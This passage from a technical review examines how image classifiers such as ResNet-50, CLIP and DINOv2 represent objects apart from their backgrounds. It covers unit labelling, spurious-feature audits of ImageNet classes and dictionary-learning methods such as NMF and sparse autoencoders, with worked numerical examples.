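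These results are compatible with the animal-scene study. Polar bears and ice often occur together, but there is little reason to expect that of properties such as shape and horizontal position. If the vectors for an isolated bear and an empty ice landscape are more similar than those for mismatched pairs, their directions probably overlap. The composite experiment suggests that this overlap grows with the share of training images that contain both.

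RSA does not measure the size of the overlap. In the example with four photographs, distances of 1.30 for the two usual pairs and 1.35 for the other four would correlate perfectly with the pairing hypothesis, even though the albatross would be only slightly closer to the sea than to the meadow.

### Why similarity does not show use

Distances weight all directions in feature space equally, including those the head does not use. Suppose an albatross has the vector (1, 5) over the sea and (1, −5) over a meadow, while a cow in a meadow has (0, −5). The two albatrosses are 10 units apart, but the albatross over the meadow is only 1 unit from the cow. The images group by scene, yet a head that uses only the first coordinate classifies all three correctly.

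Similarly, when Zaazou and Thomas drew a two-dimensional map of CLIP's vectors for bird composites, the images grouped first by background and then by kind of bird.

Small distances between image vectors can also matter to the class scores. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared image vectors in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using 100 photographs per group. Turkish roads differed from the average pattern for Indian roads more than other Indian roads did, but sleeping and standing cats were nearly indistinguishable. Pose could still affect the class scores if the head gives a large weight to that small difference. A change of 0.1 along a direction with a weight of 20 moves a logit by 2.

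The logits in the animal-scene study are closer to evidence that the classifier uses the background. If an empty ice landscape produces a pattern of scores similar to that for a polar bear image, the scenery alone has influenced the scores. The ice may still make little difference to the decision when a bear is in the picture.

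## Labelling single units and principal components

Probes and similarity analysis test for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. Researchers can also start from the representation. They take one unit of the final layer at a time, such as one of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, and find the images that give it the highest values.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two AlexNet-type networks, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on 205 kinds of scene from the Places collection, without any object labels. For each unit, online workers saw the 60 image regions that activated it most. They named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes.

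The last convolutional layer has 256 units. In the scene network, 15 of them detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, although the network was trained without labels for any of these. Another 115 units in the scene network did not detect objects and may have encoded textures or parts. In the ImageNet network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs.

The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. Training therefore seems to produce units for whatever helps predict the label, which in an object classifier could include the background.

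### An overlap score for units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with a collection of images in which people had outlined or tagged 1,197 concepts. For each unit k, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions. The positions above the threshold form a mask M_k(x) for each image x. They compared this mask with the labelled area L_c(x) of each concept c, using intersection over union across the whole collection:

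IoU_k,c = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

If a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, aeroplanes cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both, the unit's score for aeroplanes is 4,000/36,000 = 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept with that score.

The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks down the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The types in this table come from human-written descriptions. The last column gives the share of automatic labels that human raters accepted.

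| Type of concept | Units | Share of all 256 units | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 45% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 9% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 8% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 6% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 5% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 3% | 75% |
| No agreed meaning | 62 | 24% | – |

Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. ResNet had detectors for more concepts than VGG or AlexNet, but it also has far more units in its last layer, and VGG had the highest number of distinct concepts per unit. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, apparently because the two look alike.

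The score favours compact objects over large backgrounds such as sky and walls. A unit's mask covers only 0.5 per cent of all positions, so even a perfect detector of something that fills 20 per cent of the labelled area would score 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 and fail the test.

A missing detector is also weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional feature space, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Yet a network with upper layers retrained on rotated features reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent without rotation. Concepts align with single units more often than with random directions, but a network can classify almost as well without that alignment.

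Later work tested whether scene classifiers use their labelled units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found units that detected 51 kinds of object in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy. Setting four of the layer's 512 units to zero, those that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered this to 64.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

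An "object" in these studies, such as a tree, may be foreground for one class and background for another. To find out how much of a classifier's final layer encodes background, annotators therefore have to judge each unit in relation to a class.

### Judging the top units of each class

One way to choose which units to judge is by their weights in the classification head. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) ranked units this way and found that the most important were units for dog faces and fur for "Lakeland terrier", and units for sofas, tables and fireplaces for "living room".

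Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, based an audit on this idea. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. In such robust networks, altering an image to raise one unit's value usually produces something people can recognise, but in ordinary networks it tends to produce noise.

For each class i, they averaged the image vectors of all training images that the network assigned to the class. They then multiplied the average value of each unit j by the head's weight for the class:

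importance of unit j for class i = r̄_j(i) · w_ij

A unit with an average value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the logit on average. Human annotators labelled the five units with the highest importance. For each unit, five annotators saw the five images of the class that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the response. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core.

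The first round covered five units for each of 232 classes, selected mainly for unusually high or low accuracy. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious. These pairs came from 93 classes and included all five units for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". For "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when noise covered the water and other surroundings than when it covered parts of the bird.

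*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 classes, pairing each class with its top five units. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious. At least one of the five units was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The most important units for a class are thus usually about the object, but the proportion varies by class.

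The same unit can also be labelled differently for different classes. One unit, which probably responds to mountains, was labelled spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but core for "valley" and "volcano".

The figure of 12.6 per cent (630 of 5,000) covers only the top five of 2,048 units for each class, so it doesn't measure how much of the image vector encodes background. A longer list would probably raise it, because the first round found more spurious units at ranks four and five than higher up. The importance score also considers one logit at a time, so a unit that raised all logits equally could still rank highly. The spurious labels are somewhat less reliable than the core ones. When workers examined more images, they confirmed that the unit responded to the same thing throughout in 96 per cent of core pairs but only 87 per cent of spurious pairs.

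### Principal components of a class

A unit's average contribution can hide a background that appears in only some images of a class. To find such subgroups, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined how the images of a class differ from their average. They also used a robust ResNet-50, and repeated the following steps for every ImageNet class k:

1. Multiply each training image's vector φ(x) by the head's weights for the class, channel by channel, to get ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x). The entries of this vector add up to the logit, apart from a constant.
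2. Subtract the class mean ψ̄_k and compute the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them.
3. Compute each component's contribution to the logit, α_l(x) = (1·v_l)((ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k)·v_l), where 1 is a vector of ones. The contributions of all components and a constant add up exactly to the logit.
4. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a plain grey image and alter it to make α_l as large as possible. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to class k with the highest confidence.
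5. Show a person the generated image, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heatmaps. The component is spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the five photographs all contain that thing, and the heatmaps mostly miss the class object.

A small example shows why this can detect features that are hard to find from an average. Suppose that only two channels matter for "hummingbird", one for the bird and one for a feeder. In three training photographs without a feeder, ψ is (6, 0), and in a fourth with a feeder, it is (6, 4). The mean is (6, 1), so the feeder channel has low average importance. But the photographs differ only in that channel, so the first principal component is (0, 1). It contributes 4 − 1 = 3 to the logit of the photograph with the feeder and −1 to the logit of each of the others.

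One person labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked them, and 322 components in 233 classes remained. One component for "hummingbird" responded to red feeders, which are visible in about 15 per cent of the training photographs. The image generated for this component showed a feeder and no bird.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The robust network and three ordinary classifiers (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) labelled the selected examples "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. Similarly, photographs of graffiti got the label "freight car", and photographs of eucalyptus leaves got "koala". Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem because feeders in ImageNet appear only in hummingbird photographs.

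The two audits give different totals:

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged per class | 5 units | 10 components |
| Spurious items, all classes | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes with at least one | 357 | 233 |

Neuhaus and colleagues' stricter criteria explain much of the difference. They looked for features that can make the classifier predict the class without the object, while the unit audit counted any important unit that showed the surroundings. Still, each list includes classes missing from the other. Of 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues selected from their results, the unit audit had found nothing spurious in 46, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala".

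To compare classifiers, they collected 75 photographs for each of these 100 classes, all showing the spurious feature but not the object. They used AUROC to measure how well the predicted probability of the class separates these from test photographs that do show the object. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630 on average, so when one photograph of each kind was paired, the one without the object received the higher probability in 37 per cent of pairs. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851. A ViT-B/16 scored 0.850 when trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 0.917 when first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

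These scores are for difficult cases, because each photograph had to mislead at least two of four classifiers to enter the collection. This selection put those four at a disadvantage. The robust network was affected most, because its components were used to rank the candidates. Comparisons are therefore fairer between models that were not used in the selection.

Subtracting the positive contributions of the marked components raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. So the components carry part of the background's effect, but other directions must carry some of it too. The components also don't establish geometric separation, because principal components are perpendicular by construction, and these are perpendicular only after the head's weights have rescaled the channels.

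*Corner Cases* (2025) also found large differences between classes. After it removed objects from photographs, classifiers could often still recognise the classes "snorkel" and "bobsled" from what remained, unlike dog breeds such as the Chihuahua.

### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts and so can't be given a single label. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study, led by Dreyer, of ResNet-50's penultimate layer, in which one unit responded to lipstick and wild boars and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes such units as common. *VisionLogic* (2025) found in both a ResNet and a vision transformer that one feature can respond to several concepts and that several features can respond to the same concept.

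Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, estimated that single units can explain less than 20 per cent of the final layer in the models they studied. This estimate depends on their requirement that a unit respond strongly to more than ten images. In a ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO, one unit responded to both mushrooms and water towers. Photographs that strongly activated two units at once had much more in common, which suggests that combinations of units often encode a concept more clearly than single units. This is one reason researchers also learn dictionaries of directions.

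Polysemantic units complicate the audits less than one might expect, because annotators saw images from only one class at a time. A unit that responds to both hedge mazes and terriers can still count as core for a terrier class. But the head applies the same weight whichever one activates the unit, so a hedge maze also raises the terrier logit, and other units must offset this.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split such units without changing the network's output. They did this for several models, including DINOv2, which learns without labels. They collected the image locations that activate a unit most, computed how much each channel in the previous layer contributed there, and grouped locations with similar contributions. Because a unit's value before any nonlinearity is a weighted sum of those channels, they could divide its incoming weights among new subunits, one per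 group, so that the subunits' values always add up to the original value.

Their example is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and that divides into three clearer subunits. An object and a scene can therefore share a coordinate of the last layer even though the layer before it distinguishes them. A classification head trained on these features would receive only the sum, and would have to use other units to distinguish dogs from oceans.

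### Automatic audits and medium activations

Human annotation is slow, so some recent audits use a second model to name the units. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) cut out the parts of images that activate a unit most, convert about 30 of these crops into CLIP vectors and average them. They compare the average with CLIP's vectors for concepts that a user has listed as valid or spurious for a class. For "ox", the spurious concepts include a cart and a palm tree. They flag units that match neither list as unexpected, so they can find features that nobody thought to test for.

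Averaging is a weakness for polysemantic units, because the mean of lipstick and wild boar crops may resemble neither. The method therefore also measures how much a unit's examples differ from one another. CLIP also has its own associations, and if it represents oxen and carts similarly, the audit may fail to distinguish them.

Both the automatic and the human audits rely on the images that activate a unit most, which can hide a weaker response to the background. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed this with artificial images of squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60 per cent of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They trained a small convolutional network to name the shape, then ranked test images by the logit for "square".

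The six highest-ranked images were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Among six random images with a logit near zero, three were other shapes on the left. In those three, position apparently raised the logit for "square" while shape lowered it. The similarities between the network's penultimate-layer vectors also showed a faint grouping by position.

Six images are a small sample, and the experiment ranked images by a logit rather than by a unit of the image vector. But the same thing could easily happen with a unit. Suppose a unit has the value 10 for an albatross over the sea, 4 for the empty sea and 0 for a meadow. Its five highest-ranked photographs would all show albatrosses, and annotators would label it core. Only the photographs with values around 4 would reveal that it also responds to water. Audits based on the top images therefore probably miss some of the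 responses to background in units labelled core.

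## Factorising activations into a dictionary of concepts

A combination of units often encodes a concept more clearly than any single unit. Dictionary methods learn such combinations from the activations, without concept labels, and people name the results afterwards. The methods can therefore find a background feature that nobody thought to probe for. But their assumptions about what a concept is partly determine what they find.

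### Codes, directions and constraints

A researcher collects n feature vectors of length d, from grid locations or from whole images, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. The method then looks for c directions, which form the rows of D, and for a matrix Z of codes, which give the amount of each direction in each vector. The product ZD should be as close to A as possible:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖²_F over Z and D

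This is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. If a vector has the codes (2, 0, 0.5), its approximation is twice the first direction plus half the third.

Without further conditions, the problem has no unique answer, because ZM and M⁻¹D have the same product as Z and D for any invertible matrix M. *Into the Rabbit Hull* treats five common methods as the same problem with different constraints:

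| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the directions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | One code is 1, the rest are 0 | None | Each vector belongs to a single concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Perpendicular | Smallest error for a given number of directions, but positive and negative parts can cancel |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative values | No negative values | Concepts can only add up |
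| Archetypal analysis | No negative values, sum of 1 | Weighted averages of real vectors | Each vector is a mixture of extreme examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes them, and few differ from 0 | None in the basic form | There can be many more directions than dimensions |

NMF suits the final grid of ResNet-50 because the grid's values are never negative. NMF can only add concepts together, so a direction that mixed beaks with grass would add grass to every photograph with a beak. This favours separate directions for things that sometimes occur apart. The final tokens of a vision transformer contain negative values, so NMF does not apply to them directly.

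A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes codes z from a feature vector h, and a decoder, which reconstructs the vector:

z = σ(E(h − b₀) + b),  ĥ = Dᵀz + b₀

Training adjusts E, D, b and b₀. In the most common form, σ sets negative values to zero, and the training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_c|), so each nonzero code adds to the loss. Other versions keep only the k largest codes. Many combinations of the 32,000 directions can reconstruct a vector of 768 numbers, and the sparsity constraint favours those that use few directions.

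### How a wing and the sea can become one concept

Suppose three channels respond to wings, water and grass respectively. Two crops of albatrosses over the sea have the pooled vectors (2, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and a crop of a meadow has (0, 0, 3). A dictionary with the directions (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduces all three vectors exactly. Its first concept combines wings and water. Giving wings and water separate directions would require a third entry without reducing the error, which is already zero.

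The sparsity penalty even favours the merged concept. If all directions have length one, the merged direction reproduces (1, 2, 0) with a single code of √5 ≈ 2.24, while separate directions need codes of 1 and 2, which total 3.

A photograph of an empty sea, (0, 3, 0), is not enough to separate wing from water, because a dictionary can add a direction for water and keep the merged one for albatrosses. A photograph of a wing without water, (2, 0, 0), helps because building it from the merged and water directions takes 2 × (1, 2, 0) − 4 × (0, 1, 0), and NMF does not allow the negative code. With three entries, separate directions for wing, water and grass are then the only exact solution. A sparse autoencoder with a fourth entry could still keep the merged direction, because using that direction lowers the penalty for albatrosses over the sea.

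A concept that combines bird and sea is therefore weak evidence that the network fails to distinguish them. In this example, the network has a separate channel for each, and the factorisation merges them because of the choice of photographs and the constraint. Merging is less likely if each row of A is a single grid location, since wings and water mostly occupy different locations, but earlier layers may already have mixed the two.

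### The first factorisations of the final grid

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of ImageNet classifiers. It combined the activation grids from a set of images into one matrix, with a row for each location, so each concept's codes form a heatmap for every image.

Factorising photographs of a gymnast with one concept produced a region covering most of her body. Using two concepts separated her midsection from her limbs, using three also separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth concept covered the beam. The factorisation therefore assigned separate concepts to the gymnast's body parts and a background object without labels for either. It also separated pyramids, animals and people in a set of tourist photographs, although "pyramid" is not an ImageNet class.

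For five sets of photographs, Collins et al. compared the heatmap of a single concept with the outline of the main object.

The intersection over union ranged from 0.41 to 0.65. These scores partly reflect the threshold. Each mask kept only the highest quarter of the heatmap values, so an object that fills half of the picture area could not score above 0.5. Collins and colleagues also warn that a single concept may highlight the background instead of the object.

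The next step was to connect such concepts to the class scores. ACE, a 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues, clustered the features of image segments, but it assigned each segment to one cluster and discarded outliers, so nobody could tell how much information it lost. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues replaced the clusters with a factorisation of the activations. They could then pass the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and compare the resulting predictions with the originals.

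### Splitting a class score exactly

In a network with average pooling, every step after the final grid is linear. If ZD reproduces the grid up to an error, the logit for class k is

logit_k = Σⱼ mⱼ(w_k · dⱼ) + w_k · ē + b_k

Here mⱼ is the mean code of concept j over all locations, dⱼ is its direction, w_k and b_k are the head's weights and constant for the class, and ē is the mean error vector. Each concept contributes its mean code times w_k · dⱼ, a weight that is the same for every image. These contributions, the error term and the constant add up exactly to the logit.

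Nonlinear steps follow the earlier layers, so a concept's weight there varies from image to image, and Zhang and colleagues had to average it. In a transformer with a class token, the split works for a dictionary of the vectors passed to the head, but not for a dictionary of the final patch tokens.

The split is exact, but it depends on the dictionary. Suppose the head's weights for "albatross" are 2 for the wing channel, 0.5 for water and 0 for grass. The crop (2, 4, 0) has a logit of 6, leaving out the constant. With separate directions, the wing contributes 4 and the water 2. With the merged direction, one concept contributes all 6, and a person who names it "albatross" will not notice that a third of the score comes from the water.

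Zhang and colleagues tested how much the error term matters, using ResNet-50 models for ImageNet and for bird species. They learned dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts from the images of each class. PCA preserved the original predictions best, NMF was close behind, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent when the models classified from features reconstructed with PCA or NMF. The test allowed only the top five classes as candidates, which made agreement easier.

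### CRAFT and the context of a class

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied NMF to random crops of images instead of single grid locations. They selected the images that the network assigned to a class, even if the label was different, and averaged each crop's features over its grid. They argued that factorising single locations can produce one concept for grass at the top of a picture and another for grass at the bottom. But NMF ignores position, so this should happen only where the network's features differ by position.

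For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet-50, CRAFT found six concepts that appear to be the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Only the engine and blade are parts of the saw. The network also classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people with shovels. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such concepts are.

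To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiplied all codes by independent random factors between 0 and 1 and recorded how much the class score varied. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when only its own factor varies:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except i)] / Var(Y)

At the final layer, where the score Y is linear, each concept's Sobol index is proportional to the square of its contribution. If a wing contributes 4 and water contributes 2, their indices are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2. The water accounts for a third of the logit but a fifth of the variance, so ranking concepts by Sobol index gives less weight to small background contributions than the exact split of the logit does.

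CRAFT also divides a concept further by taking the 10 per cent of crops with the highest codes for it and factorising their features from an earlier layer. One reason Fel and colleagues gave is that neural collapse also merges the different concepts of a class towards the output.

Learning a dictionary from one class increases the risk in the albatross example, because few photographs of that class show an empty sea or an albatross on land. Photographs from all classes include more of the combinations needed to learn a dictionary that separates the albatross from the sea.

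### "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes such a dictionary for the base version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The model represents each image as 261 tokens (256 patches, the class token and four registers), each consisting of 768 numbers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with 32,000 concepts, of which 8 are active for each token. It reconstructs more than 88 per cent of the variance in the tokens.

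To find out which concepts matter for a task, they trained a linear classifier on the tokens and multiplied each concept's average code by its weight, as in the exact split. ImageNet classification used a broader range of concepts than outlining objects or estimating depth. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all responded to boundaries. Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers and encoded properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one concept was exclusive to the class token, and it was active in every image.

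For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object. The paper calls these "Elsewhere" concepts. In photographs of rabbits, for example, such a concept covers the surroundings but not the rabbit. It disappears when the rabbit is removed, even though it looks like a concept for grass or soil.

The researchers tested this by hiding random parts of each image, using 8,000 masked versions per explanation. For every pixel, they averaged the concept's activation over the versions in which that pixel was visible. These averages were highest on the animal, although the concept itself was active around it.

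A heatmap over the background therefore does not necessarily mean that a model relies on the background. Suppose a concept has the code 1 at 39 locations over the sea and 0 at 10 over an albatross, and its weight for "albatross" is 2. With average pooling, it adds 39 × 2/49 = 1.59 to the logit, and its heatmap covers exactly the sea. The heatmap is the same whether this is a concept for water or an "Elsewhere" concept, but removing the bird distinguishes the two. A water concept stays active, so an empty sea will raise the albatross score, whereas an "Elsewhere" concept drops to zero.

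The paper interprets the pattern as a kind of spatial logic, in which a token encodes that the object is in the image but not at that token's location. Part of the pattern may come from class evidence spreading to background locations, as it does in other transformers, but that would not explain why the concept is absent from the object. The paper gives examples such as rabbit, fox and cat but does not count how many classes show the pattern. The masks show that the concepts depend on the object, but a concept could also depend on the background, such as the grass around a rabbit.

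### Doubts about directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set of nearly perpendicular ones. *Into the Rabbit Hull* began with this hypothesis but found several results that fit it poorly.

For comparison, the researchers computed 32,000 directions spread almost as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions. The largest cosine between any two was 0.066. The learned directions overlapped more than these, and more than random ones. Some pairs of learned directions were nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Part of the overlap may come from the method, which required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so the directions share any component common to all the activations.

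Concepts that were often active together had only slightly more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.28. The measure counts concepts as active together only when they are active in the same token, and a polar bear and the ice around it mostly occupy different tokens. The weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out that things that often appear together in images, such as polar bears and ice, shape the geometry more strongly.

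The paper proposes an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which each token is a sum of several mixtures and each mixture is a weighted average of a few typical points, or archetypes. A token might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Attention could produce this structure, since each layer adds up the weighted averages from its attention heads. A concept would then be a point or a region, and moving a token far enough along one direction would take it outside the range of real activations.

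The evidence is preliminary, and the paper presents it as such. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region of real activations, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, as expected of paths made of real tokens. Archetypal analysis with about 10 archetypes per image reconstructed tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did, but its archetypes were fitted to each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images.

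If the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations cannot determine the concepts uniquely. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two opposite triangles and also the sum of three line segments, so its shape alone does not determine which parts produced it. The paper suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between decompositions. The angle between an object direction and a background direction would also be a less useful measure of separation, because each concept could be a region with no single direction.

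Overlapping directions can make the encoder report concepts that are not in the image. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that computing all codes in one step works reliably only if the directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the direction for albatross is (1, 0) and the one for water is (0.8, 0.6). An image of an albatross without water has the activation (1, 0). An encoder that takes the dot product of this activation with each direction gets 1 for albatross and 0.8 for water, so with a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly reports water.

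Their alternative, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, chooses one direction at a time. After it selects the albatross direction and subtracts its contribution, nothing is left to explain, so the code for water stays at zero. On MNIST, with 10 active concepts per image, this autoencoder kept improving as the dictionary grew, while ordinary ones levelled off. Its directions overlapped more than theirs across the whole dictionary, but those it chose for any one image overlapped less. We can infer little about photographs from digits, but the result suggests that nearly perpendicular directions in an ordinary autoencoder may come from its encoder, and so are weak evidence of geometric separation in the network.

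### Dictionaries for label-trained classifiers

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image vectors of two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Imagenette, a ten-class subset. In both models, most classes had one dominant concept, and weaker concepts often responded to details.

In a photograph of a golf ball, the ResNet's strongest concept covered the ball, the second covered its surface texture, and the third and fourth covered parts of the golf club. The club is not part of the labelled object, so the image vector appears to encode some of the background separately from the ball. The evidence is a heatmap of one picture, and for DINOv2 such heatmaps could be misleading about what a concept depends on.

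Flovik then used the dictionary to edit the classification head. If cⱼ is the component of a concept's direction in channel j, the edit multiplies the head's weights for that channel by max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|), where α sets the strength. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the concept instead. Suppressing the dominant concept for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. In a picture of a golf ball and a church, it changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball".

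Another concept responded to tower shapes in both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for "petrol pump" but hardly affected "church", probably because churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass. A concept shared by two classes can thus matter much more to one than to the other, and the same could be true of a shared background.

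These edits are weaker evidence for the concepts than they seem. Each edit changes whole channels, so it also affects any other concepts that use them. An adaptation of ROME, an editing method that needs one example image and no dictionary, removed a class just as effectively. With only ten classes, the dominant concepts may also be little more than class directions. When Flovik repeated the experiment on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, concepts overlapped more, and one responded to babies, boys and girls.

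The most direct dictionary evidence on scenes comes from CLIP, which learns from captions. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 concepts on six of the 24 layers of CLIP's large vision transformer. Early layers encoded colours and simple textures, middle layers encoded objects, and late layers encoded whole scenes and events. The deepest layer they examined was the second to last, and they illustrate this progression with examples instead of counts. The progression is consistent with a final layer that encodes the scene, but a classifier trained on object labels may differ.

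### Instability, size and names

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries when their random starting values differ. NMF can also produce different dictionaries, because its algorithm may stop at different local solutions. A concept found in one run could therefore be an accident of that run. To address this, *Into the Rabbit Hull* requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and reports that this makes dictionaries reproducible.

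Flovik found that ten autoencoders with different starting values learned different dictionaries, but suppressing the dominant concept for a class had almost the same effect each time. This suggests that the effects of strong, class-specific concepts are stable, but it does not show that a weak concept, such as the golf club, would reappear in every run. Stability also does not guarantee that a method separates objects from backgrounds, since it could merge wing and water in the same way every time.

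Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts. With NMF, adding one concept can change all the others, while PCA keeps the earlier directions and adds a new one. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the number by how well the reconstruction preserves the predictions, and CRAFT divides only the concepts that people find unclear. In large dictionaries, one concept may be spread over several entries. Lim and colleagues found that a concept could reappear through a related entry after they removed one of its entries, so they grouped entries with similar activations and removed them together.

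The share of dictionary entries that represent backgrounds is a poor measure of how much background a network encodes. A larger dictionary might divide "water" into waves, foam and reflections, which would triple the number of water entries without any change in the network. The entries' summed contributions to the logits are a better measure, provided each entry clearly belongs to either the object or the background.

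Naming the concepts is the third difficulty, because people usually base a concept's name on the images that activate it most, as in the audits of single units. Zhang and colleagues tested how well people understand concepts by asking 157 participants to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts, each illustrated with example images. Random guesses would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

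| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People can therefore recognise many NMF concepts, although the test used regions from images that activated the concept strongly. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they reported about 78 per cent confidence with both NMF and PCA, although they were right about twice as often with NMF. Their short written descriptions of the concepts also agreed about equally well for all three methods on ImageNet.

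Tests of CRAFT had similar results. Fel and colleagues showed people five image crops, one from a different concept. Experts found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time, and other participants 61 per cent. CRAFT's explanations also helped people predict whether a classifier would choose husky or wolf. In the last session, people who saw the explanations were correct 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who saw none. For red foxes and kit foxes, however, people did worse with CRAFT (49.4 per cent) than without it (58.8 per cent).

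People can recognise a concept and still give it the wrong name. Looking at the example images for an "Elsewhere" concept, they might agree that it represents "grass around a rabbit". Only hiding the rabbit reveals that the concept depends on the animal.

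## Changing the background in the image

Researchers can test whether the class scores depend on the background by changing the image but not the network. They keep the object, change its surroundings and run the classifier again. If the differences between the scores change, functional separation fails. The test doesn't require training a probe or naming a concept.

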